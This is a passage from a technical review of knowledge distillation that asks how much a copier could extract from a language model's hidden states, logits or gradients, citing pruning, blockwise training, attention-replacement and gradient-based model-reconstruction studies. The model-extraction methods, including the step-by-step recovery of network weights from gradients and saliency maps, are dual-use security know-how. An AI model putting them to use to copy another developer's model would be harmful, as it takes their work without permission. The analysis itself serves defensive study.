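If the draft model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.8 and the target model gives it 0.6, the target model accepts a drafted "sofa" three times out of four. Replacements for rejected tokens come from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did, so the text has exactly the same distribution as text from the target model alone.

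Draft models in the EAGLE family read the target model's hidden states. *P-EAGLE* (Hui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lets a draft model work with a single layer and 2–5% of the target model's parameters, and that the main software packages for running language models support the method.

The draft model in the original EAGLE took hidden states as input and learned to predict both the target model's next final-layer hidden state and the next token. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *EAGLE-3* that giving the draft model more training data helped little. They attributed this to the hidden-state loss, which made a very small model reproduce a whole vector when only the token mattered.

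When they removed that loss, the target model accepted the first draft token more often as the training data grew. But it rarely accepted the second, because the draft model has to predict that token from its own previous output, which no longer resembled the hidden states it was trained on. Li, Wei and colleagues solved this by making the draft model continue from its own outputs during training. Because those outputs no longer had to match the target's final layer, the researchers could also feed it hidden states from low, middle and high layers. The table shows the effect of each change with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. Speed is relative to the Llama model without a draft model.

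| Draft model | Speed, conversation | Tokens per cycle | Speed, mathematics | Tokens per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-2 | 3.16× | 4.05 | 3.39× | 4.24 |
| Hidden-state loss removed | 3.82× | 5.37 | 3.77× | 5.22 |
| Inputs from three levels added | 4.40× | 6.13 | 4.48× | 6.23 |

The first improvement may come partly from extra data, since EAGLE's draft models for Llama were trained on about 68,000 conversations and EAGLE-3 added another 464,000. The separate tests with more data are better evidence that the loss was limiting the draft model. But a one-layer model has little spare capacity, so the same loss might do less harm to a full-sized student.

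EAGLE-3 shows that hidden states contain a lot of information about upcoming tokens. With Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, as the target, EAGLE-3 averaged 6.62 tokens per cycle, while a separate 68-million-parameter draft model that did not read hidden states averaged 2.24. But EAGLE-3's draft model needs the target model to process the text and supply new hidden states in every cycle, so it is not a copy and would be useless to a thief who lost access to the target. A copier needs a student that runs alone, and such a student can use the teacher's hidden states only as training targets.

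### What developers do with their own teachers

Developers can train students on anything inside their own models, but in recent reports they mostly describe using logits. Meta pre-trained the 30-billion-parameter model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) on the 256 highest logits per token from Muse Spark, its much larger frontier model. The student learned only from these logits for the first 95% of pre-training. It then switched to predicting the actual text to correct the bias caused by leaving out the rest of the vocabulary. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues also kept 256 probabilities per token. They pre-trained three models of up to four billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, with 90% of the loss on the teacher's probabilities and 10% on the text.

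Companies that made their students by pruning a larger model, which makes hidden states easier to match, have also chosen logits. *Ministral 3* (Mistral, 2026) found that the KL loss alone worked better than a tuned mixture of that loss and next-token prediction. *Nemotron-H* (NVIDIA, 2025) also used only the KL loss to restore a pruned model. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, NVIDIA, 2026) mentions matching hidden states as an alternative but uses only the final logits, which it describes as effective and simpler.

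DeepSeek stores its teachers' hidden states, but as a compact way to keep logits. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers used on-policy distillation with the teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Saving that many numbers for every token would take too much space. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the engineers instead save the last layer's hidden states and multiply them by the output matrix when they need the logits. Google provides each model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) with a draft model that takes that model's last-layer activations as input.

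Developers with full access to their teachers would have a strong reason to match hidden states if doing so made students much better. Their choice of logits therefore suggests that hidden states add little to them when teacher data is plentiful. It is weaker evidence about whether hidden states would help a copier, because a developer can run its own teacher as often as it likes and gains little from needing fewer tokens. Convenience also affects the choice, since hidden states take more storage than a short list of logits. Guigon and colleagues kept only one layer for this reason. Meta recorded Muse Spark's logits while that model was still training, so its hidden states would have kept changing.

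Developers often do without logits as well. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that most recent distillation of language models uses text written by the teacher. So even though developers rarely mention hidden states, a copier might still gain something from them.

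## Students built from the teacher's own weights

NVIDIA's researchers made a 51-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with about 46 billion tokens of training, less than 1/300 of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original. They built the student from the teacher's weights, so it started with most of what the teacher had learned from those 15 trillion tokens. The student also learned partly by matching the teacher's hidden states, but the reduction in training data can't be attributed to that alone. A copier who only receives hidden states has to start from random weights or from a different model.

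### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing parts of it. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, which has 15.6 billion parameters, to make the Minitron models, with about eight and four billion. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run 1,024 text samples through the teacher and record its activations.
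2. Score each attention head, each unit in the feed-forward networks and each dimension of the hidden states by the size of its activations.
3. Delete the parts with the lowest scores and trim the weight matrices to fit.
4. Train what remains to match the teacher's logits.

Each student trained on 94 billion tokens, one-fortieth of the number NVIDIA had used for an earlier eight-billion-parameter model. The larger student scored 63.8% on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, while the earlier model scored 54.7%. In a shorter test, the inherited weights lowered perplexity. After 1.8 billion tokens, an eight-billion-parameter student made by pruning reached 7.8, while a model of similar size that started from random weights was still at 52.

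With heavier pruning, the inherited weights were not enough. The table shows several ways to train a four-billion-parameter model. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four endings for a passage.

| Starting weights | Training target | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Text | 150 billion | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| Random | Text | 400 billion | 26.2% | 48.2% |
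| Pruned from the teacher | Text | 150 billion | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| Pruned from the teacher | Logits | 100 billion | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| Pruned from the eight-billion student | Logits | 100 billion | 42.5% | 52.0% |

All these models except the 400-billion-token run had the same compute budget. The pruned model that trained on text scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so the teacher's logits mattered as well as its weights. The table doesn't include a student that started from random weights and learned from logits, which is the kind a copier could train.

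Muralidharan and colleagues also tested whether matching hidden states as well as logits improves the student. It helped slightly when they removed half of the teacher's 32 layers. Matching the starting vectors and the third-from-last layer lowered perplexity from 8.63 to 8.51, but pairing the student's last layer with the teacher's middle one raised it to 9.39. When the student kept all its layers, hidden states made no clear difference: after 18.9 billion tokens, it scored 58.0% on MMLU with them and 58.3% without. In Guigon and colleagues' joint method, the hidden-state loss may have had too little weight to matter. Muralidharan and colleagues avoided this problem by continually scaling that loss to the size of the logit loss.

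### Training each block separately

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) relied much more on hidden states. To make the 51-billion-parameter student, they looked for a more efficient version of each of the teacher's 80 layers. They considered six options for each layer's attention and nine for its feed-forward network, ranging from keeping the original to removing it. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible students, far too many to train.

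They therefore trained the parts separately. Each candidate block receives the hidden state that enters the corresponding teacher block and learns to reproduce the one that comes out:

loss = MSE(t, s) / MSE(t, 0)

Here t is the teacher block's output and s is the candidate block's. If t is (3, 4) and s is (3, 3), the loss is 1/25 = 0.04. A candidate that returned only zeros would have a loss of 1. Because each student block takes its inputs from the teacher, it doesn't depend on the other student blocks, and all of them can train at once. This divides the copying into shallow problems, which is why hidden states are attractive in theory. One billion tokens were enough for the training.

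However, the candidates also started from the teacher's weights. To make a smaller feed-forward network, Bercovich and colleagues measured how much each middle unit contributes to the output:

Cᵢ = |xᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is the unit's value and wᵢ holds its outgoing weights. A unit with the value 3 and outgoing weights (0, 0.1) scores 0.3, while one with the value 0.5 and outgoing weights (3, 4) scores 2.5, so the researchers would remove the first unit even though it is more active. They averaged this score over many tokens. For attention with fewer heads, they averaged the teacher's key and value weights. They trained each new attention part alongside the teacher's original feed-forward network, and each new feed-forward network alongside the original attention. With 20 options for each part and 80 blocks, they had to train 3,200 candidates instead of the 32,000 needed to train every pairing.

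Next, they put each candidate into the teacher in turn and measured how much the teacher's predictions changed. A solver used these scores to choose the best combination within limits on speed and memory. The chosen student kept the teacher's blocks at full size from layer 16 to layer 42. Finally, they trained the whole student on 45 billion tokens to correct the errors that build up across separately trained blocks. The student scored 80.2% on MMLU, compared with 81.7% for the teacher.

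Bercovich and colleagues also tested students made in other ways.

| Student | Training after choosing the blocks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | None | 78.4% |
| Parts deleted, but none replaced | None | 75.4% |
| Blocks trained and chosen using only books | None | 74.8% |
| Blocks chosen one at a time instead of jointly | None | 70.7% |
| Largest blocks within the limits | None | 23.1% |
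| Standard method | 10 billion tokens | 79.7% |
| Blocks chosen at random | 10 billion tokens | 66.0% |
| Teacher's design with random weights | 10 billion tokens | 23.4% |

The researchers made the second student without any training, by deleting some of the teacher's attention parts and feed-forward networks. It ran about as fast as the standard student and scored only three points lower, so blockwise training accounts for little of the standard student's score. The amount of blockwise training also made little difference to MMLU scores, which were 78.3% with 250 million tokens and 78.5% with a billion.

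The student trained only on books scored 64.5% on science and mathematics questions, compared with 70.4% for the standard student. The books were mostly literary works, so most of its knowledge of science must have come from the teacher's weights.

Good blocks do not always work well together. Choosing the largest ones within the limits produced a student that did no better than guessing. Inherited weights also don't preserve every ability. The 51-billion-parameter student, which had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, averaged 11.6 on tests with about 65,000 tokens, while its teacher averaged 78.1. A similar student that trained on another ten billion tokens of long texts kept 98% of its teacher's score at that length.

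The last row of the table is the most important for theft. Bercovich and colleagues trained a model with the teacher's design but random starting weights on ten billion tokens, and it scored about as well as guessing. The student that inherited the teacher's weights scored 79.7% after the same number of tokens. So little training was enough only because the student started from those weights.

The result does not show that hidden states would be useless to a copier. Bercovich and colleagues do not say which loss they used for the random-weights model. If they used their usual combination of logits and hidden states, even matching all 80 layers could not make up for the missing weights within ten billion tokens. If they trained it to predict ordinary text, the test is not evidence about distillation. MMLU is also a poor measure of early progress, since Muralidharan and colleagues' four-billion-parameter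 model still scored near chance after 400 billion tokens. A randomly initialized student could learn a good deal from hidden states before its MMLU score rose.

### Hidden states against logits when the weights are inherited

Bercovich and colleagues also compared losses for the final stage of training. All the students in the table had the same blocks. The first had no further training, and each of the others trained for about five billion tokens. The hidden-state loss is DistilBERT's cosine loss, applied after every layer. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, which a language model grades out of ten. The average is the mean of the MMLU score and ten times the MT-Bench score. The last column is the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions on held-out text.

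| Training target | MMLU | MT-Bench | Average | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.39 | 8.67 | 82.55 | 0.19 |
| Text | 78.55 | 7.71 | 77.83 | 0.31 |
| Logits | 79.33 | 8.68 | 83.07 | 0.10 |
| Hidden states | 79.40 | 8.74 | 83.40 | 0.16 |
| Text and logits | 79.26 | 8.85 | 83.88 | 0.14 |
| Text and hidden states | 79.04 | 7.80 | 78.52 | 0.30 |
| Logits and hidden states | 79.61 | 8.87 | 84.16 | 0.11 |
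| All three | 79.45 | 8.66 | 83.03 | 0.14 |

Adding hidden states to logits raised the average by 1.09 points. MT-Bench accounts for 0.95 of that, and it seems too noisy to support the conclusion. When Bercovich and colleagues varied the amount of blockwise training, they made another student under similar limits and tested it straight after choosing its blocks. It scored 8.98 on MT-Bench and 78.54 on MMLU, and its average of 84.17 matched the best result in the table without the extra five billion tokens. Adding text to logits also raised the MT-Bench score, but adding text to logits and hidden states together lowered the score.

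The other two measures show almost no benefit. MMLU rose by 0.28 points, and the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. For the NVIDIA student, matching hidden states alone worked about as well as matching logits, whereas the Qwen3-1.7B student that matched only hidden states was unusable. The difference is probably because the NVIDIA student already had the teacher's output matrix and very similar hidden states.

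Hidden states had a clearer advantage in a smaller experiment from May 2026. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* presents DMI-Lib, a tool for recording a model's internal values while it runs, and tests the use of the recorded hidden states for distillation. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model that the researchers had first trained on half of HellaSwag. They made each student by copying some of the teacher's layers, trained it on the same half and tested it on the other.

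| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.02% | 26.46% | 41.80% |
| Correct answers only | 29.53% | 42.99% | 57.20% |
| Logits | 33.75% | 52.15% | 62.79% |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.18% | 55.14% | 64.75% |

The teacher scored 76.95%. The logits added 4.2 to 9.2 points over training on the correct answers alone. Hidden states added a smaller further gain at all three student sizes, so that gain is probably real. But it comes from one test with a small training set, where hidden states have usually helped most. Unlike a copier's student, these students also had the teacher's width and copies of its layers, so their hidden states had a natural match in the teacher.

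### Replacing the attention

Another group of methods keeps nearly the whole teacher and changes only how tokens exchange information. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so it slows down as the text grows. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + φ(kₙ) vₙᵀ

Here kₙ and vₙ are the key and value of the new token, and φ is a function that researchers choose or train. To get the attention output, the model multiplies the summary by φ(qₙ), where qₙ is the token's query, and rescales the result. State space models such as Mamba-2 use a similar summary but gradually reduce the contribution of older tokens.

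Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to a version of Mamba-2. Their method, MOHAWK, used three billion tokens in three stages:

1. Each new component learns to mix tokens in the same proportions as the teacher's attention map.
2. It learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's attention block.
3. The researchers copy the teacher's remaining weights into the student, including the feed-forward networks, and train the whole student on the teacher's token probabilities.

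In the first two stages, the components train independently on inputs from the teacher. Bick and colleagues report that using the third stage alone worked substantially worse than using all three. They also found that the more closely a component matched the teacher's attention block, the better the finished student learned the teacher's predictions.

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, needed only 40 million tokens. They first froze all of the teacher's weights and trained just the functions φ until the linear attention gave nearly the same outputs as the original. For an eight-billion-parameter teacher with 32 layers and 32 heads in each, this means training

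32 × 32 × 2 × 128 × 64 = 16.8 million weights,

or 0.2% of the model. They then made small corrections to the attention weights while the model trained on ordinary text. Neither step was enough alone. This doesn't show that hidden states work better than logits, because the second step did not use the teacher's logits.

Zhang and colleagues also found a practical reason to train a large model in separate pieces. When they trained all the linear attentions together, the error in later layers could be 200 times that in earlier ones. With Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, this joint training did not produce a usable model, even though every layer had its own target. They got a usable model by training smaller groups of layers separately, which required the teacher's hidden states as inputs to each group as well as targets within it.

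Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted models with up to 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000. They copied all of the teacher's weights that had a counterpart in the new design, including those in the attention, and trained the new attention on the teacher's attention outputs for 100 million tokens. The whole student then learned from the teacher's logits and, in the original version of the method, finished with longer texts. They describe what happened when they changed the procedure, though without giving scores:

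- Without the attention-matching step, the loss stopped falling at a higher level, and longer training did not help.
- With random starting weights in the attention, the student was consistently worse but still reasonably good.
- With the feed-forward networks and starting vectors frozen while the student learned from logits, it did much worse.
- Matching attention maps first, as in MOHAWK, brought no benefit.

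The first result is the best evidence in this group that a student can learn something from hidden states that it does not learn from logits. It agrees with Bick and colleagues' finding about their third stage. In both cases, though, only the attention was new, and the student's feed-forward networks came from the teacher. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that these networks contain most of a model's factual knowledge, which would explain why a student with random attention weights still did fairly well.

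Their comparison of the three methods also shows how much a student can lose while keeping most of its teacher's weights.

| Method | Teacher | Teacher's MMLU | Student's MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 41.8% | 24.2% |
| LoLCATs, linear attention only | Llama 3, 8 billion | 66.6% | 23.8% |
| LoLCATs, some ordinary attention kept | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.1% | 54.9% |
| RADLADS | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.7% | 68.2% |
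| RADLADS | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83.4% | 77.5% |

The first two students did no better than guessing. Yet the MOHAWK student came close to its teacher on simpler tests such as WinoGrande, a common-sense test, scoring 71.7% to the teacher's 73.4%. Inherited knowledge apparently helps little on MMLU if the new attention does not work well enough.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter student from the 72-billion-parameter model. It scored 66.7% on MMLU, slightly below the same-sized student taught by the seven-billion-parameter model, even though the larger teacher scored almost 12 points higher than the smaller one. The larger teacher's student did better by at least a point on four of the other six tests. It may have been too small to store the extra knowledge. Still, the result provides no evidence that a conversion with this amount of data can transfer factual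 knowledge missing from the inherited weights.

### What a copier could do without the weights

Someone who sees the hidden states before and after every layer has everything Puzzle's blockwise loss requires. They could build their own blocks, feed each one the teacher's hidden states and train it to reproduce the teacher's next hidden states. They would need to collect the data only once, as in the DMI-Lib experiment, which reused the same stored hidden states for every student.

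Llama-3.1-70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers and nearly 0.9 billion weights in each layer, so one billion tokens would give the copier more than 9,000 target numbers for every weight in a layer. Much of the information in these numbers is redundant, and the copier wouldn't see the values computed in the middle of a layer. Even so, finding weights that fit the targets is probably harder than getting enough targets.

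Puzzle's students avoided most of that search because they started close to the answer. The copier could not do the same, and several other steps would also be impossible with recorded hidden states alone:

- deciding which of the teacher's units to keep, which requires their weights or activations inside the layer;
- training a new attention part next to the teacher's own feed-forward network;
- putting a new block into the teacher to see how the predictions change.

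The last two require running the teacher's layers on altered hidden states, as grafting does in image models. MOHAWK, LoLCATs and RADLADS also match the output of the attention alone, which is not recorded separately when hidden states are saved only after complete layers. If a provider returned those outputs too, the copier could train the attention and feed-forward parts separately, but would still have to start both without the teacher's weights.

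A copier could instead start from an open model. Its layers would already be useful, but they would be fitted to that model's hidden states, not the teacher's. When Yang and colleagues matched two such models through fixed linear maps, the student learned less from hidden states than from outputs.

To settle the matter, an experiment would need to train complete blocks from random weights on a large model's hidden states, join them, and compare the result with a student trained on the logits of the same tokens. None of the five methods here does this, because they all take most of the student's weights from the teacher. Goldstein and colleagues came closest. They started the attention from random weights but kept the teacher's feed-forward networks, which contain most of the weights. Guigon and colleagues did start with random weights throughout, but they matched only one middle hidden state.

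In such a test, the copier's student would have to replace all 80 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-70B, including the 27 that Bercovich and colleagues kept at full size. These experiments don't show how much end-to-end training it would then need, so the billion tokens used in Puzzle are not an estimate for a copier without the weights.

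## Matching gradients and Jacobians

A hidden state records what the teacher calculated for one input. A gradient also describes nearby inputs, because it gives the rate at which an output changes when each part of the input changes. A linear model is the extreme case:

f(x) = w · x, ∇f(x) = w

Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · x, where the input x and the weights w each hold d numbers. A copier needs d queries to recover w from values of f, because each value gives one equation about the weights. The gradient of f with respect to x is w, so a single gradient is enough. A model with several outputs has a gradient for each, and together these form the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

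A gradient reveals more than a value because it holds d numbers instead of one. Someone who can choose any input can estimate it from d + 1 values, by changing one input at a time by a small amount s:

∂f/∂xⱼ ≈ (f(x with s added to xⱼ) − f(x)) / s

For such a copier, receiving gradients can reduce the number of queries by a factor of at most about d. Flipping single bits, which removes the exponential gap in the sparse-parity theorem, uses the same method. The reduction can still be large, since d is 3,072 for a CIFAR image. Estimating gradients from outputs also requires very precise outputs, because it divides one tiny number by another.

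### Sobolev training

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, trained students on derivatives as well as values:

loss = Σᵢ [ℓ(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)) + ℓ₁(∇S(xᵢ), ∇T(xᵢ))]

S is the student, T is the teacher, and ℓ and ℓ₁ are measures of error such as the squared difference. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

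In simple cases, derivatives reduce the number of data points needed to determine a function. A cubic has four coefficients, which can be found from its values at four points or its values and slopes at two. If a function of d inputs consists of separate linear pieces, each piece can be found from d + 1 values or from one value and one gradient. Networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), are piecewise linear, so Czarnecki and colleagues expected a similar saving. They note that the argument does not carry over directly, because the pieces of a network share weights and their boundaries move during training. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a wide enough two-layer network can learn to fit any values and directional derivatives at well-separated training points. The theorem does not cover how the network behaves between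 those points.

Czarnecki and colleagues first tested the loss on seven standard mathematical functions, with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. It lowered the test error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small ripples. A gradient there describes the nearest ripple rather than the overall shape, so the derivatives helped only when there were many training points.

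They also distilled networks that play three Atari games into smaller student networks. The full Jacobian has a row for every possible action, so they picked a random direction v and matched only the gradient of v · log p, where p holds the teacher's action probabilities. This takes one backward pass, which works back through the network from an output to find its derivatives. On game states they had not seen, these students chose actions more like the teacher's than students trained on outputs alone did, especially when training data was scarce. The gain was small on Pong, where most actions make no difference. The experiment did not measure how well the students played.

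### Matching Jacobians by adding noise

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that a copier can get much the same training signal from outputs. Let e(x) = T(x) − S(x) be the difference between the two models on one output. Add random noise ξ to the input, with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate:

e(x + ξ) ≈ e(x) + ξ · ∇e(x)

E[e(x + ξ)²] ≈ e(x)² + σ² ‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

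Squaring the first line and averaging over the noise removes the cross term and gives the second line. Distilling on noisy inputs therefore matches both the outputs and the Jacobians. For example, if the models agree at x but the teacher's slope is 3 and the student's is 1, noise with σ = 0.1 produces an average squared error of 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

The derivation ignores curvature. A ReLU network has no curvature within a linear piece, so the result is exact if the noisy input stays in the same piece as x. In a smooth network, curvature adds another term proportional to σ², which is zero when the student matches the teacher's output at x.

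Srinivas and Fleuret tested direct Jacobian matching on CIFAR-100. A nine-layer teacher, trained on the full set, reached 64.78% accuracy. The four-layer student learned from 1 to 500 images per class. To save computation, the researchers matched only the gradient of the output for the correct class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
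| Labels only | 5.69 | 13.90 | 20.03 | 37.60 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |
| Gain from Jacobians | 1.65 | 6.42 | 5.63 | 3.02 | 1.51 | −2.08 |

Like matching hidden layers, matching Jacobians helps most when data is scarce, but here it makes the student worse when training uses the full set. By logarithmic interpolation, a student trained only on outputs would need about twice as many pictures to match the Jacobian student at five or ten per class, and 1.5 times as many at 100. VID reduced the number of pictures needed by more, although the experiments used different networks and pictures.

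Jacobian matching was also hard to apply to deeper networks. With a 34-layer teacher and a nine-layer student, training did not reduce the Jacobian loss. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the signal faded as it passed back through the layers. They had more success matching the Jacobians of the vision attention maps that Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced. Training lowered this loss by 26% for the shallowest pair of layers but only 1% for the deepest. On indoor scenes with ten pictures per class, matching these Jacobians as well as outputs and attention maps raised accuracy from 28.4% to 29.3%. A student that started from ImageNet weights reached 43.8% without a teacher.

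Noise is also a poor substitute for gradients. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) distilled groups of four networks into a smaller student. Adding random noise to the pictures brought the student's Jacobians hardly any closer to the teachers'. A random direction among thousands of input dimensions is nearly at right angles to the few that affect the output, so the student learns little about the gradient from each noisy picture. Nam and colleagues therefore used a teacher's gradient to choose the direction to alter each picture in. This matched the Jacobians better and raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary distillation and 80.4% with random noise, but made no clear difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10.

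Gradients from a separate network, trained in the same way as the teachers, also worked for matching Jacobians. A copier might therefore be able to choose useful inputs with its own model's gradients and query the teacher only for outputs. But the separate network in this experiment was unusually similar to the teachers, so gradients from a copier's model would probably work less well.

Gradients can also transfer behaviour that outputs on ordinary inputs do not show. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) started with a teacher that resisted adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They used only natural pictures to train students with different designs to produce input gradients similar to the teacher's. In some cases the students became almost as resistant as a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

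### Recovering a network from its gradients

For some small networks, a copier can use gradients to calculate the weights instead of training a student. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, give an algorithm for networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, Aᵢ · x)

with d inputs, h hidden units and one output. Aᵢ holds the weights going into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight coming out. The gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are active at x. It stays constant until one of the units switches on or off, and then it changes by exactly that unit's wᵢAᵢ.

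The two-layer network solved earlier from its hidden values shows how this works. Its function is

f(x) = 3 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 0.9) both units are active and the gradient is (1, −4). At (0.9, 1) the first unit is off and the gradient is (−2, −1). The difference, (3, −3) or 3 × (1, −1), is the first unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The function depends only on this product and its sign, so the copier does not need to separate the incoming weights from the outgoing weight.

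The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Search along it by repeated halving for two very close points with different gradients, and subtract one gradient from the other. Repeat this for each of the h units.
3. Ask for 2h ordinary outputs and solve linear equations to find the signs.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this recovers an exactly equivalent function from O(h log h) queries that return values and gradients. A copier who receives only values needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has dh + h weights and each query returns one number.

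If d = 10,000 and h = 100, the model has 1,000,100 weights. Ignoring constants, the gradient method needs 100 × log₂ 100, or about 660 queries. The constants in the proof raise this to a few thousand. With values alone, the copier needs on the order of a million queries. Milli and colleagues' value-only version, which estimates each gradient by changing one input at a time, takes 10,000 times as many queries as their gradient version, or about 6.6 million ignoring constants.

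Using gradients reduces the number of queries but not the amount of data. Each gradient contains 10,000 numbers, so 660 gradients contain 6.6 million. A provider that limited only the number of queries would miss how much data each one returns.

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms. The units' incoming weight vectors must be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. No two of these vectors may point in nearly the same direction, or the search may fail to separate their units. The proof assumes that each vector has length 1, which does not restrict the function. The copier must know h, receive exact values and gradients, and be free to choose any real-valued input. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

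For those, they trained a student of the same design on both the teacher's outputs and its gradients, and compared it with a student trained only on outputs.

| Teacher | Pictures | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1,000 times |
| Two layers | Handwritten digits | 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | At least 100 times |
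| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times |

When the teacher was the convolutional network for digits, the student reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. Gradients reduce the number of queries by less as the teachers become more complex. For ResNet-18, they reduce it by a smaller factor than they increase the size of each reply, since a CIFAR-10 gradient has at least 3,072 numbers and the output has ten.

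The saving also depends on the student's design. Gradients still reduced queries about tenfold when a VGG11 student copied ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 student copied VGG11. This may partly explain why Srinivas and Fleuret, whose student had fewer than half as many layers as its teacher, found a much smaller benefit. Milli and colleagues' output-only students were also basic, in that they did not use the extra unlabelled pictures that reduced Jagielski and colleagues' queries at least sixteenfold.

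Gradients helped even more when the queries were random noise instead of pictures. The convolutional digit student reached 84% after ten gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 output queries. Someone copying a model without suitable inputs would therefore gain the most from gradients.

### Explanations as a source of gradients

A company may return gradients without intending to reveal the model. A saliency map, which shows how much each pixel affected a classifier's decision, is often an input gradient. Smoothing the gradient does not necessarily prevent copying. Milli and colleagues' student models learned as well from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture, as from unsmoothed gradients.

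*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, September 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which tried to copy a model. In one, the copier had no real pictures and generated its own queries. With gradients, it needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 million for a method that estimated the gradients from outputs. This eightfold reduction is close to Milli and colleagues' result for large classifiers and far below the theoretical limit of about d. Smoothed gradients worked less well in this case, so how much smoothed gradients reveal depends on the attack and the pictures.

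Other explanations can also help. In a comparison that Oksuz and colleagues consider cleaner than most, students trained on predictions and feature-importance maps were 9.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than students trained on predictions alone. On handwritten digits, the gain was only 1.3 points. Many other studies changed the training method or the choice of queries when they added explanations, so their gains can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Oksuz and colleagues also found few mature attacks on explanations from text or language models.

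### Gradients in language models

Text is discrete, so a language model's output has no derivative with respect to a token, but researchers can differentiate with respect to the token's input embedding instead. This gradient is less informative than one for an image, because the model never receives the points between two tokens' embeddings as input, and the slope at one token may poorly predict the effect of replacing it with another. A copier with only an ordinary text interface cannot estimate the gradient from outputs, because the interface does not accept slightly altered embeddings.

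*Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022) tested this approach on BERT. A six-layer student was trained to match a 12-layer teacher's logits and the gradient of the teacher's highest class probability with respect to each input embedding. The teacher's and student's gradients were scaled to length 1. The student used the teacher's input embeddings, which stayed fixed during training. The evaluation used the average of five scores on four language tasks, and the correlation between how much each word in a set of film reviews affected the teacher's answers and how much it affected the student's.

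| Training | Average score | Correlation of word importance |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7 | – |
| Logits | 83.1 | 0.312 |
| Logits and hidden states | 83.2 | 0.316 |
| Logits and gradients | 83.5 | 0.497 |
| Logits, hidden states and more gradients | 83.7 | 0.535 |
| Teacher | 85.0 | 1 |

Matching gradients made the student rely on the same words as the teacher much more often but improved its scores by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. When the student started from DistilBERT, the full method scored 0.2 points higher than matching logits and hidden states. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the student, also had to be switched off during training because it distorts the gradients. With dropout on, the full method scored 83.2. Like the earlier BERT results, these gains may not carry over to generative models.

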